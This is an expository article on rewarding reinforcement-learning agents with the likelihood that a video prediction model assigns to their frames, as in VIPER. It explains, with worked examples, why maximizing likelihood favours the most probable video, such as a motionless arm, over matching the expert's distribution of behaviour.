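# Mode seeking and distribution matching in agents rewarded for the likelihood of expert video

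## Rewarding an agent for how probable its video looks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Supplying the reward is often the hard part. If the reward comes only when the robot has fetched the cup, the agent has almost nothing to learn from until its first success. According to *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the usual remedy is to reward every bit of progress, but this requires new engineering for each task, typically with access to a simulator's internal state.

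One way to train an agent is to record an expert at work, fit a model that predicts each next frame of the recordings, and reward the agent for producing camera images to which the model assigns a high probability. This doesn't require anyone to write a reward function for the task or know which actions the expert took. However, the agent earns the most reward by producing the most probable video, which may not show the expert's range of behaviour or finish what the expert set out to do.

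### Imitation without the expert's actions

Most imitation learning starts from pairs of states and actions. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. But the actions are often missing. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot by moving its arm by hand while the robot records its joint angles (the state) and joint torques (the action). This is laborious and sometimes impossible, and a video of someone in a kitchen contains no torques. Even recorded actions may be useless to a learner with a different body. For example, a slow robot cannot copy a fast one command by command.

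Learning from observation is imitation learning without access to the expert's actions. The learner sees only a sequence of states or images and must find actions that produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it needs a score for what happened, not a record of the correct actions. A predictive model can provide that score. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) fitted a model to expert trajectories that could score a new trajectory by how likely the expert was to produce it. Those trajectories were sequences of states, and a reward from video applies the same idea to raw frames.

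### The probability of a video

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with each successive reward discounted by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

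The expert distribution, p, is the probability of each possible video when the expert acts. Only recordings drawn from p are available, so the model fitted to them is written p_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights. The agent distribution, q, is the probability of each possible video when the agent's policy acts in its environment. The agent only chooses actions, which the environment and the camera turn into images, so it may be unable to produce a video that has a high probability under p_θ.

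Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible videos, but a model can build up the probability of any given one frame by frame. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its frames, each taken given the frames before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln p_θ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ln p_θ(x₁) + ln p_θ(x₂ | x₁) + ln p_θ(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

If the three frames have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the video has probability 0.36, and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. The likelihood reward is one term of this sum, the log-probability that the video model assigns to the agent's next frame given the earlier frames. Without discounting, the return over an episode is therefore the log-probability of the agent's entire video, excluding the first frame, which the agent doesn't control.

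In practice, models predict each frame from a limited number of past frames, called the context window. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of 16 frames, because computing a likelihood over the whole video takes a lot of computation. Something the robot did or failed to do 20 frames ago therefore affects the reward only if the more recent images still show evidence of it.

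We need three more quantities to compare an agent's videos with an expert's. Suppose only two videos are possible, A and B, and the expert produces A 75% of the time while the agent produces each 50% of the time.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average negative log-probability that the distribution assigns to videos drawn from it. The expert's entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562, and the agent's is 0.693, the maximum for two videos.

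Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability, under one distribution, of videos drawn from another. For videos drawn from the agent and probabilities taken from the expert, it is 0.5 × 0.288 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 0.837.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the distribution that supplied the videos. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For the agent's videos, KL(q‖p) = 0.837 − 0.693 = 0.144. The order of the arguments matters. For the expert's videos, KL(p‖q) = 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131. These two values are close, but they can be very far apart when one party often does what the other almost never does.

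### VIPER

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working method, VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards), which later papers still extend or use as a baseline. An image compressor is trained first, then a video predictor, then the agent.

The compressor, a VQ-GAN (vector-quantized generative adversarial network), replaces each frame with a small grid of discrete codes from a learned codebook, and a decoder can rebuild the picture from these codes. VIPER uses an 8 × 8 grid for the simplest scenes and a 16 × 16 grid for scenes with a robot arm. Because each frame becomes a short string of symbols, a network can assign a probability to each symbol in turn, as a language model does with the words of a sentence.

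The video predictor is an autoregressive transformer of the VideoGPT type, which predicts each code from the preceding codes in the same frame and the codes of earlier frames. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize the likelihood of the expert recordings. The log-probability of a frame is the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes. A frame of 64 codes, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of 64 × ln 0.9 = −6.74. If the probability of one code drops to 0.01, the frame's log-probability falls to −11.24, whether that code belongs to the cup or to a shadow on the wall.

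After this the model's weights stay fixed, and the agent begins to learn. At each step it takes an action, the environment returns a new frame, and the frozen model computes

r_t = ln p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

from that frame and its predecessors. The frame, the action and the reward go into a store of past experience, and the reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on samples from the store. In the released code this algorithm is DreamerV3, which learns its own model of the environment and practises inside it, though the method works with others too. No action appears in the formula. The agent's choices reach the reward only through the images they cause. The model also never has to generate video during this phase; it only scores frames that already exist, which is much faster. The published agents received a novelty bonus on top of the likelihood reward.

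The experts in the recordings were mostly programs. For the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that must run, balance or swing, Escontrela and colleagues took 1,000 episodes from trained agents and kept the best 50. They masked the scoreboard in the Atari recordings, which improved the agents' later play. For RLBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, they used only every fourth frame because the arms learned to stay almost still at the full frame rate.

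VIPER was tested on 15 tasks from the control suite, 7 Atari games and 6 RLBench tasks, and compared with a "task oracle", an agent trained on the true task reward. On the control suite, VIPER came close to the expert's level from pixels alone and fell slightly short of the oracle, which had the simulator's full state and a dense reward. On Atari, it approached the oracle's performance. On RLBench, it did better than the oracle because the true reward there arrives only after a long series of correct actions, while the likelihood reward arrives with every frame. VIPER also beat Adversarial Motion Priors, an older imitation method in which a second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's.

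Escontrela and colleagues also trained one model on recordings of two robot arms, with 23 tasks for the first arm and 30 for the second. The two sets had 20 tasks in common. With that model as the reward, the second arm learned a task that the recordings showed only on the first.

These were strong results for 2023, but they are weak evidence about which behaviour the reward favours. The scores measure task reward, and an agent with one way of running can score as well as an agent with ten. Keeping the best 5% of episodes also removed most of the failures and idling from the control-suite recordings, so an agent that copied almost any remaining video would look like an expert.

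Yang and colleagues later tested VIPER with agents that looked different from the expert. A grey agent still learned reasonably well from video of an orange expert on most of eight control tasks, but performance collapsed on three further tasks where the agent had a thicker body than the expert. Their method, XIPER, first translates the agent's frames to look like the expert's and then computes the same likelihood reward.

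Li and colleagues retrained VIPER as a baseline for robotic manipulation and added its reward to the task's own sparse reward for success. On 12 tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, the agents reached a success rate of 39.9%, compared with 56.8% for agents without a learned reward. On 4 tasks from ManiSkill, the figures were 40.9% and 74.6%. On a real arm, with policies trained on a fixed set of demonstrations relabelled with each method's reward, VIPER succeeded in 16.7% of 30 trials. These results are weak evidence of how well VIPER can do when tuned, because they come from a competitor's implementation that used a different learning algorithm from the released code's DreamerV3. But they do show that a likelihood reward can make an agent worse at a task even when it is also rewarded for success. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to visual distractions, and one of their measurements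 supports this explanation. A heavy change of lighting shifted VIPER's reward on expert MetaWorld videos by 49.7%, although the robot's behavior was the same.

According to Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, diffusion models, which produce video by removing noise step by step, have become the dominant architecture for video models. Some newer rewards don't use a probability at all. *Dream2Reward* (2026), for example, uses a generative model to predict what a successful change would look like and compares the agent's actual change with it. The likelihood reward is still the easiest to analyse, because its return has an exact meaning.

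### Ten ways to fetch a cup

Yang and colleagues write that a higher likelihood reward indicates a trajectory that "more closely matches the expert distribution". This wording, though natural, conflates how probable a single trajectory is with how well an agent matches a distribution. Matching depends on the agent's whole range of videos and how often it produces each one.

A small example shows how mode seeking differs from distribution matching. An expert operates a robot that fetches a cup, and the recordings are split into clips of equal length. In 80% of the clips, the robot fetches the cup in one of ten ways that look different, such as reaching from the left or going over the kettle. Each way makes up 8% of the clips. In the other 20%, the robot stands still, perhaps because the camera was running while the operator was busy elsewhere, and these clips all look the same.

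We assume that each way of fetching counts as one video and standing still as one more, giving eleven possible videos. We also assume that the model is perfect, with p_θ equal to p, and that the agent can produce any of the eleven. Real recordings satisfy none of these assumptions, but any problem that remains under them cannot come from a badly fitted model or from the agent's physical limitations.

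The agent could aim for the most probable video, the mode of the expert distribution. The mode here is standing still, with a probability of 0.20 and a log-likelihood of −1.61. Fetching the cup is four times as common overall, but it is split among ten videos, each with a probability of only 0.08 and a log-likelihood of −2.53. An agent that always produces the most probable video therefore never fetches the cup.

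Another target is distribution matching, where q equals the expert distribution p. The agent then uses each of the ten ways 8% of the time and stands still 20% of the time. It succeeds in 80% of its attempts and reproduces the expert's idle clips as faithfully as the rest.

The example stipulates that the expert's goal is to have the cup. The videos alone do not establish this, since an operator who wanted the robot to rest for a fifth of the time would have left the same recordings. Burnwal and colleagues note the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an expert's reward function from demonstrations, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Given the stipulated goal, the right agent fetches the cup in 100% of its attempts, in any of the ten ways, and never stands still.

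## Why the most probable video is not a typical one

In the cup example, the most probable video is also a common one, since the robot stands still in one in five clips. Real recordings are longer and more detailed, and no two match pixel for pixel. The most probable video can then be one that the expert has never produced and almost certainly never will. This would be true even with a perfect model, because the probability of a long video is the product of many smaller steps' probabilities, and even the largest such product can be tiny.

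### A thousand flips of a weighted coin

Escontrela and colleagues explain the problem with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Someone flips it 1,000 times. Heads is likelier than tails on every flip, so the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads. Its log-probability, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms), is

1,000 × ln 0.6 = −510.8

A sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-probability of

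600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4 = −306.5 − 366.5 = −673.0

All heads is therefore e^162 times, or about 10^70 times, as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads. Yet nobody will ever see it, because its probability is about 10^−222. Each sequence with 600 heads is even less probable, but there are about 5 × 10^290 of them, so their combined probability is 2.6%. Sequences with between 554 and 646 heads have a combined probability of 99.7%.

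A likelihood reward scores each video individually, regardless of how many similar videos exist. The agent's task is therefore like naming the single most probable sequence of coin flips.

The same thing happens with movement. Suppose that at each step an expert's arm stays still with probability 0.4 and otherwise moves in one of three directions, each with probability 0.2. On average, the arm moves in 60% of the steps. Over 100 steps, though, the most probable video shows an arm that never moves. Its log-probability is −91.6, compared with −133.2 for any particular video with the usual mix of 40 still steps and 60 moving ones. The expert would produce the motionless video about once in 6 × 10^39 recordings.

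### The typical set

In everyday speech, a typical video is one that looks ordinary. Information theory has a narrower meaning. Take a sequence of n symbols from a source with an entropy of H per symbol. The sequence belongs to the typical set if

|−(1/n) ln p(x₁, …, x_n) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The weighted coin has an entropy of 0.673 nats per flip. For all heads, the average negative log-probability is 0.511 per flip, which is much too low. With ε = 0.02, the typical set consists of the sequences with 551 to 649 heads, and these have more than 99.8% of the probability.

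The asymptotic equipartition property, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, makes this general:

−(1/n) ln p(x₁, …, x_n) → H as n → ∞

Almost every long sequence from the source has nearly the same log-probability per symbol, close to the negative of the source's entropy per symbol. For independent symbols, this follows from the law of large numbers, because the log-probability of the sequence is a sum with one term per symbol, and the average of many such terms approaches its expected value. The property also holds for many sources whose symbols depend on one another, as long as their statistics stay the same over time. A recording of a robot fetching a cup has a beginning and an end, so the theorem can guide reasoning about video but isn't guaranteed to hold.

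A sequence can belong to the typical set and still look very odd. With a fair coin, every sequence is equally probable, so 1,000 heads is in the set. With the weighted coin, 600 heads followed by 400 tails is also in the set. It would therefore not be enough to reward an agent for matching the expert's average log-likelihood instead of maximizing log-likelihood, because many strange videos would also earn that reward.

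*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for images based on this idea. The test flags a batch of images as out-of-distribution if their average log-likelihood is too far above or below that of the training images. It caught several out-of-distribution datasets that a simple cut-off for low likelihood would miss, but the results varied drastically between kinds of model.

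Continuous quantities such as brightness have a density, which is probability per unit of volume, and here too the peak can be far from the samples. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian, or bell curve, in d independent dimensions, centred on a uniformly grey image. With a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2). This is highest at the centre, but the surface area of a sphere of radius r in d dimensions grows as r^(d−1). The probability that a sample lies near distance r is proportional to the product of these two terms, which is largest at r = √(d−1). When d is large, nearly all samples lie at a distance close to √d.

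VIPER's frames have 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, so d would be 12,288 and √d about 111. The grey image would have e^6,144 times the density of a sample at that distance from it, but no sample would look like it.

### Blank, blurred and cartoon-like images

Fitted image models behave in much the same way. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported early evidence of this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as frogs, horses and ships. They trained another Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Then they scored images from other datasets, expecting low likelihoods. The scores below are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode an image using the model, divided by the number of pixel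 values. A lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from a foreign collection | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| One flat colour | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model trained on photographs of frogs and ships gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of frogs and ships, and it gave a flat grey image a higher likelihood than either. Two other kinds of model also gave higher likelihoods to image collections they had not been trained on. One of them was PixelCNN, which is autoregressive like VIPER's video predictor. Averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap in likelihood almost unchanged, so one unlucky training run cannot be the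 cause.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the house numbers having about the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but varying less around them, which puts them nearer the middle of the distribution. When the researchers moved the pixels of any image towards mid-grey, its likelihood rose. Yet the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

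These models were small even for 2018. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the most probable images of diffusion models. A diffusion model normally adds a little fresh randomness at each step as it removes noise. Karczewski and colleagues ran the model normally down to a chosen noise level and then left out the randomness for the remaining steps. This produces the most probable completion for Gaussian data, but only an approximation of it for real images. Even so, on CIFAR-10 the result was more likely than all 512 ordinary completions they compared it with at each noise level.

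The resulting images were blank if the switch came at a high noise level, cartoon-like at a moderate level and blurred at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. In a separate test on photographs of faces, blurring an image always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

Karczewski and colleagues also compared the likelihood of the face images with their size as PNG files, a format that stores predictable pictures in fewer bytes. The correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in the image was 97%. The wide range of the 1,344 images, from sharp to extremely blurred, helps to make the correlation this high, and it could be weaker among sharp photographs alone. Information theory predicts the connection, since an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an image of probability p, which gives the most probable image the shortest description.

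The preference for plain images can be very strong, as an example with VIPER's 64 codes per frame shows. Suppose an expert almost always works in front of a crumpled cloth, and each code for the cloth is equally likely to be any of four values. A particular arrangement of folds has a log-probability of 64 × ln 0.25 = −88.7. Once in a million frames, something covers the lens and the picture goes black. The black frame has a log-probability of ln 10^−6 = −13.8, so it is the mode by 75 nats.

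The same problem occurs in generating sound. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a fast speech generator by scoring its output with a slower, frozen model, much as VIPER scores an agent's frames. They added a term that rewards the generator for the spread of its output. Without it, they write, the generator would collapse to the frozen model's mode, which "counter-intuitively, does not yield a good sample". Even with this term, they needed a penalty on the sound's power in each frequency band to help keep the generator from whispering.

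### The peak depends on the coordinates

For continuous data there is a further difficulty, which is that the location of the peak depends on how someone has chosen to write the data down. A change of coordinates stretches some volumes and squeezes others, which changes the density. If an invertible function f turns x into new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |∂f/∂x|

where |∂f/∂x| is the factor by which f stretches the volume around x.

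Suppose one pixel's brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) with density 2x, which peaks at white. If another camera stores x³ instead of x, the stretching factor is 3x² and the density of the stored value is 2x / 3x² = 2/(3x). This density is lowest at white and rises without limit towards black, so the peak has moved to the other end of the scale although the brightness itself has not changed. The probability that x exceeds 0.5 is 75% with either camera.

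Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that re-encoding the data can put the density ranking in any order, even with a perfect model. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is an invertible re-encoding, which changes only one coordinate, that makes every point's density equal to its score. Switching to polar coordinates also changes the ranking, because the stretching factor moves the peak of the high-dimensional Gaussian from the centre out to the shell where the samples are. The typical set depends on the encoding too, since its definition uses the same densities.

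So "the most probable video" has no fixed meaning for continuous data. A model of pixels and a model of learned features can both be perfect and have different modes. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the probability of a whole region, such as all the clips in which the robot fetches the cup, stays the same when the coordinates change. The ratio between two densities at the same point also stays the same, because the stretching factor cancels. A KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of such a ratio, so it doesn't change either. Matching the expert's distribution, unlike producing its most probable video, is therefore a well-defined aim in any coordinates.

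VIPER's reward is the probability of discrete codes, not a density, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But someone still has to decide which pictures share a code, and Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices of this kind also change the probabilities. If the compressor gave all ten ways of fetching the cup the same codes, fetching would have a probability of 80% and be the mode. If it recorded every flicker of the lights, the clips of standing still would no longer be identical, and their 20% would be split among many videos.

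Escontrela and colleagues report that when the grid of codes was too small, it left out important parts of a scene, such as the ball in the Atari game Breakout.

### Agents that stand still

The motionless arm in the example resembles VIPER's RLBench arms, which hardly moved at the full frame rate because the video model gave high likelihoods to stationary arms. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the short interval between frames and the slow start of the demonstrated movements both contributed. Neighbouring frames were almost identical, so copying the last frame predicted the next one very well.

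A rough calculation shows why it helped to train the model and compute the reward on only every fourth frame. If an arm shows no visible change between neighbouring frames 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it shows no change across four steps only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. Standing still therefore loses most of its advantage, even though the demonstrations are the same.

Escontrela and colleagues saw a failure with a different cause in one comparison, where they replaced the video model with a variant of BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), a network that predicts a compressed description of future frames. The agent was then rewarded for how closely the real frame matched the prediction, rather than for the frame's probability. These agents often ended up in a stationary pose.

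The BYOL predictor gives a single deterministic forecast, so it cannot represent an expert who might go left or right, and its forecasts were poor more than a few steps ahead. Because an agent that holds still is easy to forecast, this failure shows that a reward for predictability can favour stillness, but it is not evidence about the mode of the expert distribution.

Escontrela and colleagues also predict that if the model saw no earlier frames, it would score each frame on its own, and the best policy on many tasks would be to find the single most probable frame and stay there. They reached this prediction by reasoning rather than by experiment, but it fits their finding that a longer context improved performance, up to a point.

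When recordings are noisy, an agent may seek out situations where the video model is certain of the next frame. If ten next frames are equally probable, even a perfect imitator of the expert earns only ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for that step, while a step with only one possible outcome earns 0.

### True modes and spurious peaks

A video can have a high likelihood under the fitted model p_θ for two reasons. It may be a true mode, with a high probability under the expert distribution p, as standing still is in the cup example. Or it may be a spurious peak, which exists only in p_θ because the model overestimates that video's probability.

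Training does little to prevent spurious peaks. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives a probability of one in a million to an absurd video the expert would never produce, and scales all other probabilities down to compensate. The average log-likelihood of expert videos falls by about 0.000001 nats, which no test on held-out recordings would detect. The absurd video would appear about once in a million videos generated from the model. But its log-likelihood is −13.8, far higher than the −673 an ordinary long video might have. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so an agent able to produce the absurd video may well find it. Experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged body, found spurious peaks, as the section on entropy bonuses describes.

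It is often hard to tell whether a peak is spurious. A video's absence from the recordings is not enough to show that it is. No collection of coin-flip records contains 1,000 heads, even though that is the true mode. The cartoons that Karczewski and colleagues found look like obvious errors because the data contained none, but that absence alone does not prove that they are errors.

Researchers disagree about the house-number images for a similar reason. Le Lan and Dinh cite researchers who assume that such images cannot occur under the true distribution of the training photographs, and who therefore blame the fitted model. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption, since even the slightest random noise in the pixels would give every image a tiny chance of occurring. Their own argument does not depend on any modelling error. Nalisnick and colleagues left the question open in 2018.

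The stationary arms in RLBench are easier to classify. A motion planner produced the demonstrations by moving the arm to carry out the task, so a video in which the arm never moves should have practically no probability under p. The model, however, used only four frames at a time. It could correctly predict that an arm that has barely moved for a few frames will barely move in the next one, yet be unable to detect that the arm had been idle since the start. On this reading, the motionless video was a spurious peak, built from short-range predictions that were each reasonable.

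More recordings, a longer context or a better network can remove a spurious peak, but not a true mode, because even a perfect model would reproduce it.

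## What maximizing likelihood alone makes optimal

A video model's likelihood can peak at a strange video without any agent learning to produce that video. The behavior an agent learns depends on what its objective makes optimal, which takes one line of algebra to work out for a likelihood reward.

### Likelihood, divergence and entropy

Without discounting, an agent's average return is the average log-probability of its videos, written E_q[ln p], where E_q stands for an average over the agent distribution q. This is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so, with H(q) for the agent's entropy, the definition of the KL divergence gives

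E_q[ln p] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

Maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing KL(q‖p) plus the entropy of q, where q is the distribution of the agent's videos and p is the expert distribution. The agent can therefore raise its return by moving closer to the expert distribution, which lowers the divergence, or by making its videos less varied, which lowers the entropy. Lowering either by one nat while the other stays fixed raises the return by the same amount.

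Here are the scores of four agents in the cup example:

| Agent | KL(q‖p) | Entropy H(q) | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stands still | 1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Imitates the expert perfectly | 0 | 2.34 | −2.34 |
| Always fetches the cup, using all ten ways equally | 0.22 | 2.30 | −2.53 |
| Always fetches the cup in the same way | 2.53 | 0 | −2.53 |

The perfect imitator scores 0.73 nats less than the motionless agent, and all of its loss comes from the variety in its behavior. The two agents that always fetch the cup get the same score, although one is close to the expert distribution and the other produces only one of the eleven videos.

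*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) derives the same identity for any agent with a distribution over the observations it wants. Its example uses a target made of two bell curves, centred at 1 and 4. Minimizing the KL divergence made the agent's distribution reproduce the target almost exactly, while maximizing the average log-density shrank it to an extremely sharp spike at the target's mode. As such a spike narrows, its average log-density approaches the target's log-density at the mode, while its divergence from the target grows without limit.

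Millidge and colleagues connect this to a habit psychologists call probability matching. When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time. Always choosing the better option would win 90% of the time, but matching wins only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so an agent that maximizes reward won't do it.

### Scoring higher than the expert

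The identity also provides a test for lost variety. With a perfect model, new expert videos have an average log-likelihood of −H(p), and so do the videos of a perfect imitator. If an agent scores Δ nats higher than this, rearranging the identity gives

H(q) = H(p) − Δ − KL(q‖p)

If the agent's videos score Δ higher than the expert's on average, the agent's entropy must be at least Δ lower, because the divergence is never negative. An agent that scores well above expert videos has therefore over-concentrated. The comparison should use held-out expert videos, because a model can memorize its training videos and assign them too high a likelihood.

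However, the test can miss a collapse. An agent that stands still 20% of the time and otherwise always reaches from the left scores exactly −2.34, the same as the perfect imitator, so a score equal to the expert's is not evidence of variety.

A fitted model p_θ gives expert videos an average log-likelihood that is KL(p‖p_θ) lower than their true one, so an agent may score slightly above them only because the model fits poorly. One way to avoid this is to compare the agent with videos generated from the model, whose average score is −H(p_θ). The inequality then holds exactly for p_θ, but generating the videos takes extra computation.

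Escontrela and colleagues plotted the likelihood reward for expert and random videos, averaged over 40 trajectories, and found that it clearly separated the two. Testing for over-concentration also requires the trained agent's score. They also ran agents on the control suite without the novelty bonus, which comes close to rewarding likelihood alone, and report that behaviour collapsed. The collapse fits the identity, but it could also have happened because the agents explored too little and got stuck in poor behaviour before finding the most probable video. Escontrela and colleagues warn of such early convergence.

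Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, observed over-concentration more directly. They fitted a density to the states and actions in a single demonstration and used its logarithm as the reward. They added one bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions and another for variety in the states it visited. With the state bonus close to zero, a simulated running cheetah earned a task reward of 5,697, against the expert's 4,142. A larger state bonus lowered the task reward to 4,511 but brought the cheetah's choices of action closer to the expert's, reducing the normalized divergence from 0.32 to 0.17.

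Kim and colleagues attribute the extra speed to the agent concentrating on the mode of the expert's trajectories. However, individual runs varied enough for the two divergences to overlap, and the action bonus was still on, so the agent was not maximizing likelihood alone. Its excess over the expert was in task reward, not log-density, though for the cheetah the fitted density did rise with forward speed. On Ant, the smaller state bonus also increased the divergence, from 0.32 to 0.51, but task reward fell slightly, so over-concentration does not always make an agent look better than the expert.

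### Why a fixed reward cannot single out matching

Replacing the logarithm with some cleverer function of the expert's videos would not solve the problem. Consider a deterministic world, in which the agent's actions fully determine the video. Let R(x) be any reward for a whole video x that stays the same however the agent behaves. It could be the log-likelihood, the likelihood itself or the closeness of a video's log-likelihood to the expert's average. The agent's expected return is

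Σ q(x) R(x)

The expected reward is linear in q. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it is a weighted average of the rewards and cannot exceed the largest one. An agent that always produces a video with the highest reward is therefore optimal, and it needs no randomness.

A varied agent can also be optimal, but only if every video it produces receives the highest possible reward. Otherwise, it could increase its expected reward by replacing a lower-reward video with a better one. Distribution matching is therefore optimal only if every video in the expert's repertoire receives the highest reward. But then every other mixture of the expert's videos is optimal as well, including producing the same video every time. Unless the expert has only one video, a fixed reward cannot make matching the only optimum.

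A likelihood reward scores the expert's videos equally only if the expert produces them all equally often. If someone deleted the idle clips from the cup recordings, each of the ten ways would have a probability of 10% and a log-likelihood of −2.30. Standing still would no longer be optimal. But an agent that reached from the left every time would get the same reward as one that used all ten ways, so the reward would do nothing to preserve the variety.

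The proof fails if the reward depends on the agent's current distribution. For example, the reward ln p(x) − ln q(x) has an average of −KL(q‖p). An agent that stands still 91% of the time and uses each way of fetching the cup 0.9% of the time earns ln(0.20/0.91) = −1.5 for standing still and ln(0.08/0.009) = 2.2 for fetching, so it gains by fetching more often. As it does so, the reward for fetching falls. When q equals p, every video earns 0, and any further shift lowers the average. A mixture can be the only optimum because the return is no longer linear in q.

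In Adversarial Motion Priors, the reward also changes with the agent because the classifier keeps learning, but training can still fail. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that when this method learned from videos of many tasks at once, the classifier came to label every frame of the current task as fake, which left the agent with nothing to learn from.

### Experts who hardly vary

If the expert nearly always does the same thing, mode seeking and distribution matching lead to almost the same behaviour. Suppose one video makes up 99% of the recordings and ten others share the remaining 1%. An agent that always produces the common video has a divergence of −ln 0.99 = 0.01 nats from the expert. It scores −0.01 and a perfect imitator scores −0.08, so collapse improves the score only slightly and removes little variety. Millidge and colleagues note that the two objectives become identical in the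 limit of a sharply peaked target.

This condition is stricter than it may seem, because it applies to whole videos. An expert who takes the usual action with probability 0.99 at each of 500 steps completes the usual sequence only 0.7% of the time. The most probable video would then leave out all the expert's small deviations, so an agent that always produced it would not match the expert's distribution, though the difference may be harmless.

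VIPER's experts on the control suite were probably close to this case. Their performance had levelled off on a fixed task reward, and an optimal expert for such a reward doesn't need to vary its behaviour. Selecting only the best episodes would have narrowed the range further. The motion planner behind the RLBench demonstrations finds routes by random sampling, so its paths probably varied more. People in a kitchen vary even more, so good scores on the control suite are weak evidence of what a likelihood reward would do with recordings of them.

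### Two doors

Some of the variety in a video comes from the world rather than from the expert's choices. Suppose an expert faces two doors. Door A always leads to the same room. Door B leads to one of six equally likely rooms, and nobody can influence which. The expert takes door A 30% of the time and door B 70% of the time.

The video of door A has a probability of 0.30, and each of the six videos of door B has a probability of 0.70/6 = 0.117. An agent that always takes door A scores ln 0.30 = −1.20, and one that always takes door B scores ln 0.117 = −2.15, whichever room it finds. The return is a weighted average of these two scores, so the agent takes door A every time, although the expert takes door B more often.

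The score for door B has two parts:

ln 0.70 − ln 6 = −0.36 − 1.79 = −2.15

The first part measures how often the expert makes this choice, and door B would score much higher on that part alone. The rest is a penalty for not knowing which room comes next. For door B to score higher overall, the expert would have to take it more than six times as often as door A, or more than about 86% of the time. By the KL divergence, always taking door B is closer to the expert than always taking door A, at 0.36 nats against 1.20. This is because H(q) is the entropy of whole videos, so it includes the randomness of the rooms as well as the agent's own, and this offsets the penalty. An entropy bonus on the agent's actions reduces the bias against door B but doesn't remove it, as the section on entropy bonuses shows.

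Escontrela and colleagues say that one of VIPER's limitations is this preference for states where the video model is least uncertain. The two-door example shows that a better model would not help, because even a perfect one would be uncertain about the rooms behind door B.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem in animals. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of brain function developed mainly by Karl Friston, organisms act to minimize surprise, defined as the negative log-probability of what an organism senses, given its model of the world. Critics objected that such an organism should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

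Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model. A dark room offers little variety, but an animal that expects a rich environment will find it surprising and leave. Only an animal adapted to dark places, such as a cave dweller, would stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* draws the same distinction and attributes the problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

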